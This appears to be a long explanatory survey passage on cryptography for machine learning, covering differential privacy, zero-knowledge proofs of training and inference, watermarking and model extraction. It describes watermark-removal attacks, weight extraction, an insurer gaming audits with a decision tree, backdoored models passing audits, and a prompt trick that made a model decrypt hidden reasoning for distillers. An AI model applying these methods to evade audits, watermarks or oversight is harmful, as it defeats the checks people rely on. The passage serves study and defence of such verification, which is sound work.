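Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how the weights should change to reduce the loss (its gradient), and moves the weights by the average. An unusual example can have a large gradient and leave a recognisable trace. *Differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, adds two steps:

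1. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can contribute more than that limit.
2. Add up the gradients and add random noise, scaled to the limit, to every weight's total.

The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the batch. Every batch reveals a little more, so the trainer tracks the total $\varepsilon$. The guarantee holds only if nobody can predict the noise.

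Google used this method to train VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring $\delta$, an observer who starts at even odds on whether a particular sequence was used in training can become at most 88% sure that it was.

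Each training batch contained about 518,000 sequences. The noise on each weight was about 0.6 times the limit for one example, but across a billion weights its total length is about 19,000 times that limit. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise would be about 19 times as large as the biggest possible signal. With 518,000 examples, the signal can be larger than the noise if enough of them push the weights in the same direction.

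The model lost a good deal of quality:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without the guarantee | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. The especially low trivia score makes sense, though, because differential privacy prevents a model from learning facts that appear in only one or two sequences.

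The researchers also tested the model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without the guarantee sometimes did.

Many developers add noise only when they fine-tune a model on their own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes this approach for companies that want to protect a particular dataset from extraction. It takes less compute than private pretraining. However, the VaultGemma report warns that it can create a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorised personal information from the web.

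### A definition in the style of cryptography

Differential privacy limits an adversary's chance of winning the membership inference game described earlier, even if the adversary chooses every record. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, that chance is at most 73%. Machine learning researchers adopted the definition along with its proofs, and a large company has trained a language model that meets it, which has not happened with any definition of robustness or harmlessness.

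One reason is that a computer can check whether two datasets differ in one record, whereas a person has to judge whether a reworded advertisement is still the same advertisement. Another is that the guarantee comes from the noise and the limit on each gradient, so nobody has to prove anything about what the network has learned.

Cryptographers would still find 73% far too high, because they expect a cipher to reveal nothing to Eve and so want an advantage close to zero. A useful model can't meet that standard, because it has to reveal something about its data to everyone. Suppose a dataset has a million records and $\varepsilon$ is one billionth. Replacing every record, one at a time, would then change the probability of any result by at most about 0.1%, so a model trained on medical records would be almost the same as one trained on nonsense.

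*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation (2026)* objects that private training defends against an adversary who has the model's weights, while most users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers. Developers may therefore be giving up quality for protection they don't need. The objection is reasonable for a model whose weights stay secret, but it doesn't apply to VaultGemma, because Google published its weights.

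### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a fact about a person can be in many records. If 200 web pages, perhaps none of them written by Ann, mention that she has diabetes, removing one changes almost nothing, and the model may learn the fact from the others. In their announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model will generally be able to provide information that many training sequences contain. A model can also learn from strangers' records that people with her symptoms usually have diabetes, and someone could apply that to her even if no record mentions her.

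The choice of what counts as one record therefore matters as much as $\varepsilon$. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a person who wrote a thousand blog posts has no comparable guarantee for all of them together. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For seven copies, the general bound raises $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 14, which would let an observer become more than 99.999% sure. Sinha and McKenna write that protecting all of a user's data as one unit would be better when developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

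The value of $\delta$ needs checking too. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would have an $\varepsilon$ of 0 and a $\delta$ of one divided by the number of records. VaultGemma's training mixture contains about 13 trillion tokens, or 12.7 billion sequences, and its $\delta$ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. Noisy training doesn't fail by publishing a whole record, but $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone don't rule that out.

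A large $\varepsilon$ makes the guarantee almost meaningless. At $\varepsilon = 8$, an observer who starts at even odds could become 99.97% sure. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) tests methods that rewrite people's texts, including Reddit posts about mental health, to hide personal details. It reports results for $\varepsilon$ of 250, 750 and 1,500, all of which allow practical certainty. The rewriting may still hide much, but the only evidence for that is how well it withstands the attacks people have tried, as with any other defence in machine learning.

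## Can a company prove how a model was trained or what it computed?

A customer who pays for answers from a large model can't easily tell whether the provider ran that model or a cheaper one. Similarly, the EU's AI Act singles out models that took more than about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that regulators have to trust the developer's number. Checking it by repeating the training would cost about as much as the first run, and the developer would have to hand over its data.

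*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions other ways providers could cheat. A fine-tuning service could skip some of the customer's data, or a developer could leave out the noise that differential privacy requires. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied how a powerful but untrusted *prover* can convince a weaker *verifier* that a statement is true.

### A map in three colours

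In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets*, Alice has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. She wants to convince Bob of this without showing him the colouring. She covers every region, Bob points to a border, and she uncovers the regions on either side. She then swaps the three colours at random, covers the map again, and lets Bob choose another border.

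If Alice has a valid colouring, she passes every round, a property called *completeness*. If she doesn't, at least one border has a fault, and on a map with 100 borders Bob has at least a 1% chance of finding it each round. Her chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 1 in 23,000. *Soundness* means that a false statement has only a tiny chance of passing.

Bob learns nothing about the colouring, because he could have written the whole exchange himself. Whichever border he picks, he sees two different colours chosen at random. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier could simulate everything he sees without the prover's help. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff invented such proofs in 1985.

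On a computer, Alice replaces the covers with *commitments*. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Alice can open it later, but only to the data she started with. A company can commit to a model's weights in the same way. Systems such as the one in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also remove the need for a live exchange with the verifier. They calculate the verifier's random choices from a hash of the prover's messages, so the company can attach a finished proof to each answer.

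In principle, Alice could turn the statement "these weights produce this answer" into a map, but it would be absurdly large. Most provers for large models use the *sumcheck protocol* instead, because a neural network spends most of its time adding up products. Suppose Alice claims that the values of

$$g(x,y)=3+2x+y+4xy$$

add up to 22 over the four cases in which $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1. She adds up over $y$ alone and sends Bob the result, $7+8x$. Bob checks that $x=0$ and $x=1$ give 7 and 15, which make 22. He then picks a random value for $x$, say 5, and gets 47, so Alice must now show that $g(5,0)+g(5,1)=47$. She sends $13+21y$, and Bob checks that 13 and 34 make 47. He picks 2 for $y$ and gets 55. Finally he works out $g(5,2)$ himself, and it is 55.

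If Alice had claimed 23, she would have needed to send a line other than $7+8x$. Two different lines cross at most once, so they would almost certainly differ at Bob's random number, and Alice would have another false claim to defend. Bob calculates one value of $g$ instead of four. For a sum of a billion terms, he still needs only one, after about 30 rounds. When $g$ contains secret weights, Alice supplies the last value herself and proves that it matches her commitment.

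### Four different claims

A company might want to prove any of four things about a model, and each leaves something open:

| Claim | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|
| This output came from this model | The model may be a bad one |
| This model came from this data and procedure | The data may be bad |
| This model is nearly as accurate as any in its class | The whole class may be inaccurate |
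| This answer is correct | The next answer may not be |

Cryptographers who prove that a computer ran a program correctly usually assume that the program is the right one, but with a trained model, that assumption is the main thing in doubt. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan stress that even a proof of correct training doesn't imply that the model is accurate, robust, aligned or fair.

### Proving which model answered

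Xia and colleagues collected published costs for proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a given output. The systems range from zkLLM, a research prototype from 2024, to a commercial prover from the company Attestable:

| System | Model | Speed of proving | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for a 2,048-token prompt | One A100 chip |
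| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute | Server without AI chips |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | Server without AI chips |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 chip |

Checking a proof takes the customer milliseconds to a few seconds. Producing one is slow, partly because it must account for every intermediate value and use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips use rounded decimals. The provider therefore proves a statement about a whole-number copy of the model.

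The overhead of these proofs is falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That assumes a separate 803-second proof for every new token, but DeepProve can prove a whole answer at once. Longer texts also take less time per token to prove. In GPT-2 tests reported in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a text eight times as long took about 1.8 times as long to prove. If Attestable's figure holds up in ordinary use, overhead will no longer be a good reason to reject these proofs for medium-sized models.

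A valid proof can still mislead a customer who is paying for a large model. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters but choose weights that make the network behave like a much smaller one. For example, if most layers have weights of zero, they pass their input along unchanged. The provider can then skip those layers and still prove that the committed model gave the answer, so the customer also needs evidence that the committed model is good.

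*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The provider commits to the value of every unit in the network. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer, recalculates it from the units that feed into it, picks one of those at random, and continues back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single units anywhere in the network, but most of those checks passed even when the model had been substituted, because the substitution could usually be detected only in the late layers.

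This method gives a weaker guarantee. It is meant to catch a provider who swaps in a model that behaves quite differently, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. Its security rests partly on experiments in which several ways of forging those values failed on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. The method suits a provider who answers many queries and would be penalized if caught. If each check independently has a 10% chance of exposing a cheat, the chance that at least one of 50 checks does so is about 99.5%.

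### Proving how a model was trained

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined the corresponding proof for training. The trainer commits to the data and the model, then proves that the stated procedure produced the model from the data. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof of this kind exposes a trainer who swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes the settings. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof doesn't hide the procedure itself, which is often a trade secret.

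Training has many steps, and each needs its own proof. Xia and colleagues found that one system, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove a fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days, which a company might accept for an important model. Proving the pretraining of a frontier model would take far longer, because the model is much larger and training it takes many more steps.

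Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose reducing the cost of proofs of pretraining by checking random steps. The developer would commit to the data, architecture and starting weights, and publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network cables would record what the machines send each other, to stop the developer from inventing a consistent record of a run that never happened. An auditor would later pick steps for the developer to repeat and prove. They put the extra cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model at 2% to 10%, and the time to a working prototype at about three years. Most of this is an estimate, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the preferred method is to rerun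 sampled computations on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

A trainer can also prove something about the finished model instead of how it was trained. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base their proof on how close the final model is to the best possible one. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, have the trainer commit to a model, let an auditor choose test texts, and prove the model's score on them. By adding up timings of the separate operations, they estimate that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They call this a proof of training, but it shows only the finished model's score, so a trainer who had copied the model from a competitor could produce the same proof.

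### Training witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record the training as it happens. They want readers of a research paper to be able to check, for instance, that a model never trained on the questions in its own test. A small program runs beside the training software and does the following at every update:

1. It stores fingerprints of the weights, of the training software's internal state and of the batch of data.
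2. The trainer carries out the update, and the program stores fingerprints of the result.
3. Only then does the program decide at random whether to check this update. In 1% of cases it repeats the update from a saved copy and compares the results.
4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later alter or remove a record unnoticed.

The weights' fingerprint is their projection onto a few fixed random directions. Changing only a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The verifier needs the starting weights. It checks the chain of records and confirms that the finished model matches a fingerprint in the chain.

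In the threat model, the adversary is the trainer, who controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage, but can't break standard cryptography. Liu and Sharma also assume that the adversary can't forge, copy or modify the core of the recording program, although it runs on the adversary's machine. The fast version protects that core only by scrambling its code. Cryptographers have broken many designs of this kind, so the scrambling is the weakest part of the system. A slower version would replace it with cryptographic proofs.

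The recording is cheap. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The price is a chance of missing something. If a dishonest update escapes unless the program repeats it, then with 1% of updates checked, the chance of catching the trainer is

$$1-0.99^k$$

for $k$ dishonest updates. That is 63% for 100 updates and more than 99% for 500, but only 1% for a single one. The system caught nearly every substantial attack in the experiments, but those attacks were spread evenly over the run. If a trainer slipped in the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment one update at a time, the program would catch it 92% of the time. A trainer who put them all in one batch would probably escape, though the backdoor might then fade during the rest of training.

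The record of the data consists of fingerprints of short runs of tokens, so it can show whether a test question appeared word for word, but a reworded copy wouldn't match.

### Nearly the best in its class

Anyone with fresh examples can estimate a model's accuracy without a proof. It is harder to tell whether an accuracy of, say, 94% is as high as it should be. The provider might have stopped training early to save money, and the customer would have to train a better model to show that higher accuracy was possible.

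In 2021 Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff formalised this problem as *PAC verification*. The prover must convince a verifier that a model $h$ satisfies

$$L_D(h)\le \min_{h'\in H} L_D(h')+\varepsilon$$

where $L_D$ is the expected loss and $H$ is a class of models. The verifier should need less data or computation than it would take to learn a good model.

For example, suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it has at least a certain number of exclamation marks, and the provider's filter is wrong 6% of the time. To show that no other threshold does much better, the provider points out that 5% of all mail is spam with no exclamation marks and another 5% is legitimate mail with ten. A filter that catches that spam has to mark everything as spam, including the legitimate mail. Every threshold is therefore wrong at least 5% of the time, and the provider's filter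 is within one percentage point of the best. The customer only has to check the two percentages on a sample of mail, without trusting the provider or searching for a better threshold.

Protocols like this exist for simple kinds of rules. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), for example, constructs them for certain classes of functions whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. For a large neural network, nobody has a comparably simple argument about what all the other settings of the weights could achieve. The guarantee also holds only on average over $D$.

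### Answers that come with a proof

A model that is 99% accurate on average can still misdiagnose a particular patient. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe *self-proving models*, which learn to give an answer and then prove to a separate checking program that the answer is correct.

Suppose a model outputs 53 as the largest number that divides both 212 and 159, along with three equations: 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number dividing both must also divide their difference, 53, so no larger number can divide both. Checking this proof takes only a little arithmetic, and no wrong answer has a proof of this form.

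Soundness here holds for every input, even if an adversary trained the model, because it depends only on the checker. Completeness holds only on average, so on some inputs the model will fail to produce a valid proof and the user will get no certified answer. Developers can train such a model on examples of accepted proofs, or reward it whenever the checker accepts. Related methods already reward language models for answers that a program can check, in areas from medical multiple-choice questions to robotics. One variant uses the language model itself as the checker, but this loses the soundness guarantee because a model can approve its own mistakes.

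Some computations depend on an outside source, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory experiment. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge method works for all such computations, even if the prover and verifier may run much longer than the computation itself. Such proofs become possible if the source signs each of its answers. A company could then prove that a fitness-for-duty assessment follows from a doctor's signed findings without revealing the medical records. The signature shows that the doctor gave those findings, but not that they are right.

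### Certificates for bad models

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) examines nine published schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or private. Six were at least partly vulnerable, three of them only if the audit uses public data. The cryptography was sound in every case, but the vulnerable schemes relied on the false, unstated assumption that a good result on the audit data implies a good result on other data.

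In one example, an insurer wants to deny as many claims as it can and knows the audit cases in advance. It puts them in its training data with the correct decisions, and adds slightly altered copies of each marked "deny". It then trains a decision tree in the normal way. The tree is right about every audit case and denies nearly all other claims. A proof of training wouldn't help, because the insurer did follow the training procedure.

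Luck and colleagues tested versions of this attack on six standard datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. One decision tree was over 99% accurate on the audit data but under 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. They also trained trees that approved men and women at nearly equal rates in the audit but afterwards decided almost entirely by sex. Adding extra copies of the audit cases to the training data made the two sets appear similar under common statistical tests. The main experiments used only decision trees, which can easily memorise single cases. Early tests suggest that variants of the attack work on neural networks, but the study doesn't show how well they would work on a large language model.

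This problem can be fixed by having the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases at random. The company then proves its score on those cases. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and passes any model with up to 7% errors on 10,000 fresh cases. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 9% is then less than 0.1%. Liang and colleagues use the same order. At their estimated speeds, proving 10,000 cases on one A100 chip, with a separate 512-token proof for each, would take five to seven days for their smaller models. The auditor also needs new cases for every audit, because a company that has seen the old ones can train on them.

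An auditor can't fix proofs of differentially private training by drawing fresh cases, because the company supplies the training data. The attacker repeats a person's record many times. The proof is still valid, but the guarantee covers each copy separately, as with the repeated documents in VaultGemma's training data, so that person has much less protection than the certificate implies. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, which would expose the duplicates, but they leave the details to future work.

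An auditor can calculate accuracy, or the gap in approval rates between two groups, from a random sample, but there is no such formula for safety. Liang and colleagues suggest proving a model's score on a set of requests it ought to refuse, which their method can do as easily as it proves any other score. But the auditor draws those requests at random, so a model could score well and still fail on a request that someone finds by searching for a jailbreak. A trainer who has hidden a backdoor could also pass the audit, because a random sample would almost never include the trigger.

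## Can cryptography show where a text came from or stop a model being copied?

A company can attach a proof to an answer to show which model produced it, but a student who hands in a chatbot's essay will leave the proof out, so the evidence has to be in the words themselves. A *watermark* is a pattern that a model's owner puts in its output and can later recognise with a secret key. In their MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan treat watermarking and model theft together, as problems of ownership. Cryptography helps owners with watermarking, but with model theft it has so far helped thieves more than owners.

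### Green words

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. A watermark influences that pick. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a key and the preceding token determine which part of the vocabulary is "green", and the software makes green tokens more likely.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, someone who writes 200 tokens without knowing the key will use about 100 green ones. A text with 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above that average, and a count at least this high occurs by chance in about one in 90,000 texts. The detector needs the key, but not the model or the prompt.

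The drawback is that the watermark changes what the model writes. If it multiplies the odds of green words by seven, and "heads" is green while "tails" isn't, a model asked to toss a fair coin will answer "heads" seven times out of eight. A user who repeats the request will notice, and other answers may get worse in ways that are harder to spot.

### A watermark that users can't notice

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, replace the randomness used to sample text without changing the model's probabilities. They treat text as a string of bits, about 17 for each GPT-4 token. For each bit, the software uses the key to generate a number $u$ between 0 and 1 that looks random. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a 1, the software writes 1 when $u\le p$ and 0 otherwise. Since $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a 1 still comes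 up with probability $p$.

The detector recomputes each $u$ and scores the bit $\ln(1/u)$ if it is 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ if it is 0. For example, when $u$ is 0.1, a 1 scores 2.3 and a 0 scores 0.1. In text that has nothing to do with the key, the average score is 1. In marked text, ones tend to go with small values of $u$, and the average is

$$1+H\ln 2$$

where $H$ is the bit's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it was to the model. A bit that was a fair coin toss averages 1.69, and one the model was 99% sure of averages 1.06. To stand four standard deviations above unmarked text takes about 33 bits of the first kind or 5,100 of the second.

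If the model has only one possible answer to a question, a watermark has no choice of words to influence. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable scheme must leave such predictable answers unmarked. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) likewise guarantees recognition of edited text only if the text contains a long enough stretch with enough entropy.

The software also can't use the same numbers twice, or a user who repeated a prompt would get the same answer every time. Christ and colleagues therefore have the model write its first few words with ordinary randomness. Once those words are unpredictable enough that they will almost certainly never recur, the software feeds them and the key into a pseudorandom function, which produces the numbers for the rest of the text. The detector tries every point where the opening could have ended.

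They define undetectability with a game much like the one for encryption. A tester $D$ can send any prompts to the original model and to a second system, which is either the original again or the watermarked version. The scheme is undetectable if

$$\left|\Pr[D(\text{original},\text{original})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{original},\text{marked})=1]\right|$$

is negligible for every efficient tester. Any program that noticed the watermark would also break the pseudorandom function. It follows that no efficient measure of quality can find a difference between the two versions, which is a stronger result than any benchmark could give.

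Christ and colleagues also prove that the detector has a negligible chance of flagging text written without the key. Programs that rely on style alone have led to false accusations against students, and they wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often.

These guarantees require long texts. The detector flags a text when the total score for its $L$ bits exceeds $L$ by $\lambda\sqrt{L}$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter. With $\lambda=128$, a text would need about 34,000 bits, or 2,000 tokens, even if every bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ordinary prose is far more predictable, so it would have to be longer. A smaller $\lambda$ would allow shorter texts but weaken the guarantees.

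### Pseudorandom codes

Editing easily destroys this watermark. If a student changes one word in the opening, the detector computes the wrong numbers for everything after it. Christ and colleagues describe a version that restarts at intervals, but it still needs an unaltered stretch of text.

In 2024 Christ and Gunn proposed *pseudorandom codes* to fix this. An error-correcting code gives a string of bits a structure that survives some errors, and in a pseudorandom code the string also looks random to anyone without the key. The key can be a secret list of checks, such as whether bits 3, 17 and 40 contain an even number of ones. The software steers the model's picks towards such a string, and the detector counts how many checks the text passes.

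Unrelated text passes half of the checks. If edits flip 10% of the bits, a three-bit check still passes about 76% of the time, so an edited text would pass around 760 checks out of 1,000, which is easy to distinguish from the 500 expected for unrelated text. But an attacker could find three-bit checks by searching, so secure versions use larger checks, which edits break more easily. With ten bits per check, the pass rate after the same edits is only 55%. Generating the text adds more errors, because the software can't force a word to which the model assigns a very low probability.

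Even a robust code loses its signal if somebody rewrites every sentence. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) therefore places the watermark in the meaning of an answer. The software generates several candidate answers and uses the key to choose among them, so each marked answer requires several runs of the model. The method works best for prompts whose answers can differ widely in meaning. On average over all keys, the output has the same distribution as it would without the watermark. This guarantee is weaker than undetectability, which also covers a user who compares many answers made with one key.

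If a watermark survives edits, someone can add a libellous sentence to a marked text without removing the watermark. Detecting the watermark is then evidence that much of the text came from the model, but not that the model wrote the libel.

### How to remove a watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark *strong* if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the text much worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

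- The attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can reach a good sample of all the high-quality answers.

The attack makes a small change to the text, keeps it if the text is still as good, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all good answers. Very few of those carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would often flag good answers that people wrote themselves. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermarking scheme the company uses.

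The attack doesn't preserve meaning. A student needs only an essay that would get the same grade, so the argument is convincing for homework. It is weaker when the text must keep particular claims, because far fewer answers are then acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama2-7B, using a small language model to replace a few words at a time. The detection scores are in standard deviations above ordinary text. For quality, GPT-4 compared the texts before and after, on a scale from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better):

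| Watermark | Detection score before | After | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green words | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a variant with a fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, which preserves the model's probabilities on average | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in twenty. A school would need a much higher threshold, which would make the attack easier. The quality figures cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they don't show how often it failed.

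There are simpler ways to defeat a watermark. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which leaves the detector with the wrong preceding tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the watermark off.

Watermarks can still be useful when people don't try to remove them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI-written text out of future training data. Google marks answers from its Gemini chatbot with a system called SynthID. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers almost equally in a test of about 20 million answers. By May 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion pieces of content, including images, audio and video. OpenAI had also built a text watermark by then but hadn't released it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that nearly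 a third of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

### Model extraction as codebreaking

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) dates the problem of recovering a network's weights from its outputs to 1991. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov argued at a cryptography conference that this is really a codebreaking problem. A cipher and a simple neural network both alternate linear steps with nonlinear ones. In both cases the attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs to recover a secret, which is the key in a cipher and the weights in a network.

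A network with a single ReLU unit shows why this works. Suppose it takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns

$$\text{ReLU}(3a+4b-12)$$

The attacker knows this form but not the three constants, and can recover the whole network with four queries. Sending $(0,0)$ returns 0, so the unit is off there. Sending $(10,0)$ and $(11,0)$ returns 18 and 21, so the weight on $a$ is 3. The line through these two points reaches zero at $a=4$, the kink where the unit switches on, so the constant is $-3\times4=-12$. Finally, sending $(0,10)$ returns 28, and since $28+12=40$, the weight on $b$ is 4.

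The output of a larger network is made of flat pieces that meet along creases, and each crease is where one unit switches on or off. The attacker searches for creases and measures how the slope changes across each one. The changes are proportional to that unit's weights. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

But the change in slope doesn't reveal the unit's sign, meaning which side of the crease it is active on. For a layer of 256 units, trying every combination of signs would take $2^{256}$ attempts. Much of the later research has tried to find the signs more efficiently.

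Carlini and colleagues recovered a 100,000-parameter network trained to read handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing. Their copy's output differed from the original's by at most about three parts in 100 million. In 2024 Isaac Canales-Martínez, Adi Shamir and colleagues found the signs for an image classifier with eight layers of 256 units in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

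These attacks need the network's numerical scores, which many services hide. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks that return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". The attacker follows the boundary between two labels, which bends wherever it crosses a crease. To find the signs, an earlier method then had to trace the boundary further, starting from each of 100 to 1,000 of these bends. The new method instead compares the boundary's directions on either side of each bend. It needs about 50 bends per unit, which the attacker has usually found already, so it seldom requires more queries. The method found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

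The networks they extracted from start to finish were much smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs. Separately trained networks would have little reason to agree on noise, so this is good evidence that the attack recovered the networks themselves.

Commercial language models are safe from full extraction by these methods for now. The attacker must know the network's layout, submit any real numbers as input, and receive answers computed at high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the attacks typically require 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, which rules out the larger 16-bit image models it studies. Most large language models also use functions without sharp kinks, and users can submit only whole tokens.

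Combining exact extraction with ordinary training doesn't yet produce close copies. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried this on two classifiers of small photographs. Even though they had access to the originals' internal values during extraction, their copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

### Training on another model's answers

A competitor usually wants a model's abilities and does not need its exact weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on another model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

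Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

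OpenAI disclosed another campaign in September. The operators wanted the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which OpenAI gives to customers only in encrypted form. They copied the encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). On two days in July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users. It linked a core group to Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link.

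Nobody had to break the cipher, because OpenAI's own system held the key and did the decrypting. Cryptographers have long studied attackers who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted, and one standard precaution is to tie each ciphertext to its context so that it is useless anywhere else. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Its software now discards the reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong.

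A low average success rate is more reassuring against distillation than against prompt injection, because a distiller needs many thousands of successes. At a rate of 0.2%, 100,000 attempts would yield about 200 pieces of reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Both companies measured their own defences, and distillers will look for new methods.

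It is less clear how much the copied answers help, the main question of Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic trained student models on the answers of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Xu (许), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, students that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for those that saw only summaries. So hiding the reasoning reduces what a student learns, but the comparison doesn't show how the students would have scored without any of Claude's answers.

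### What counts as copying?

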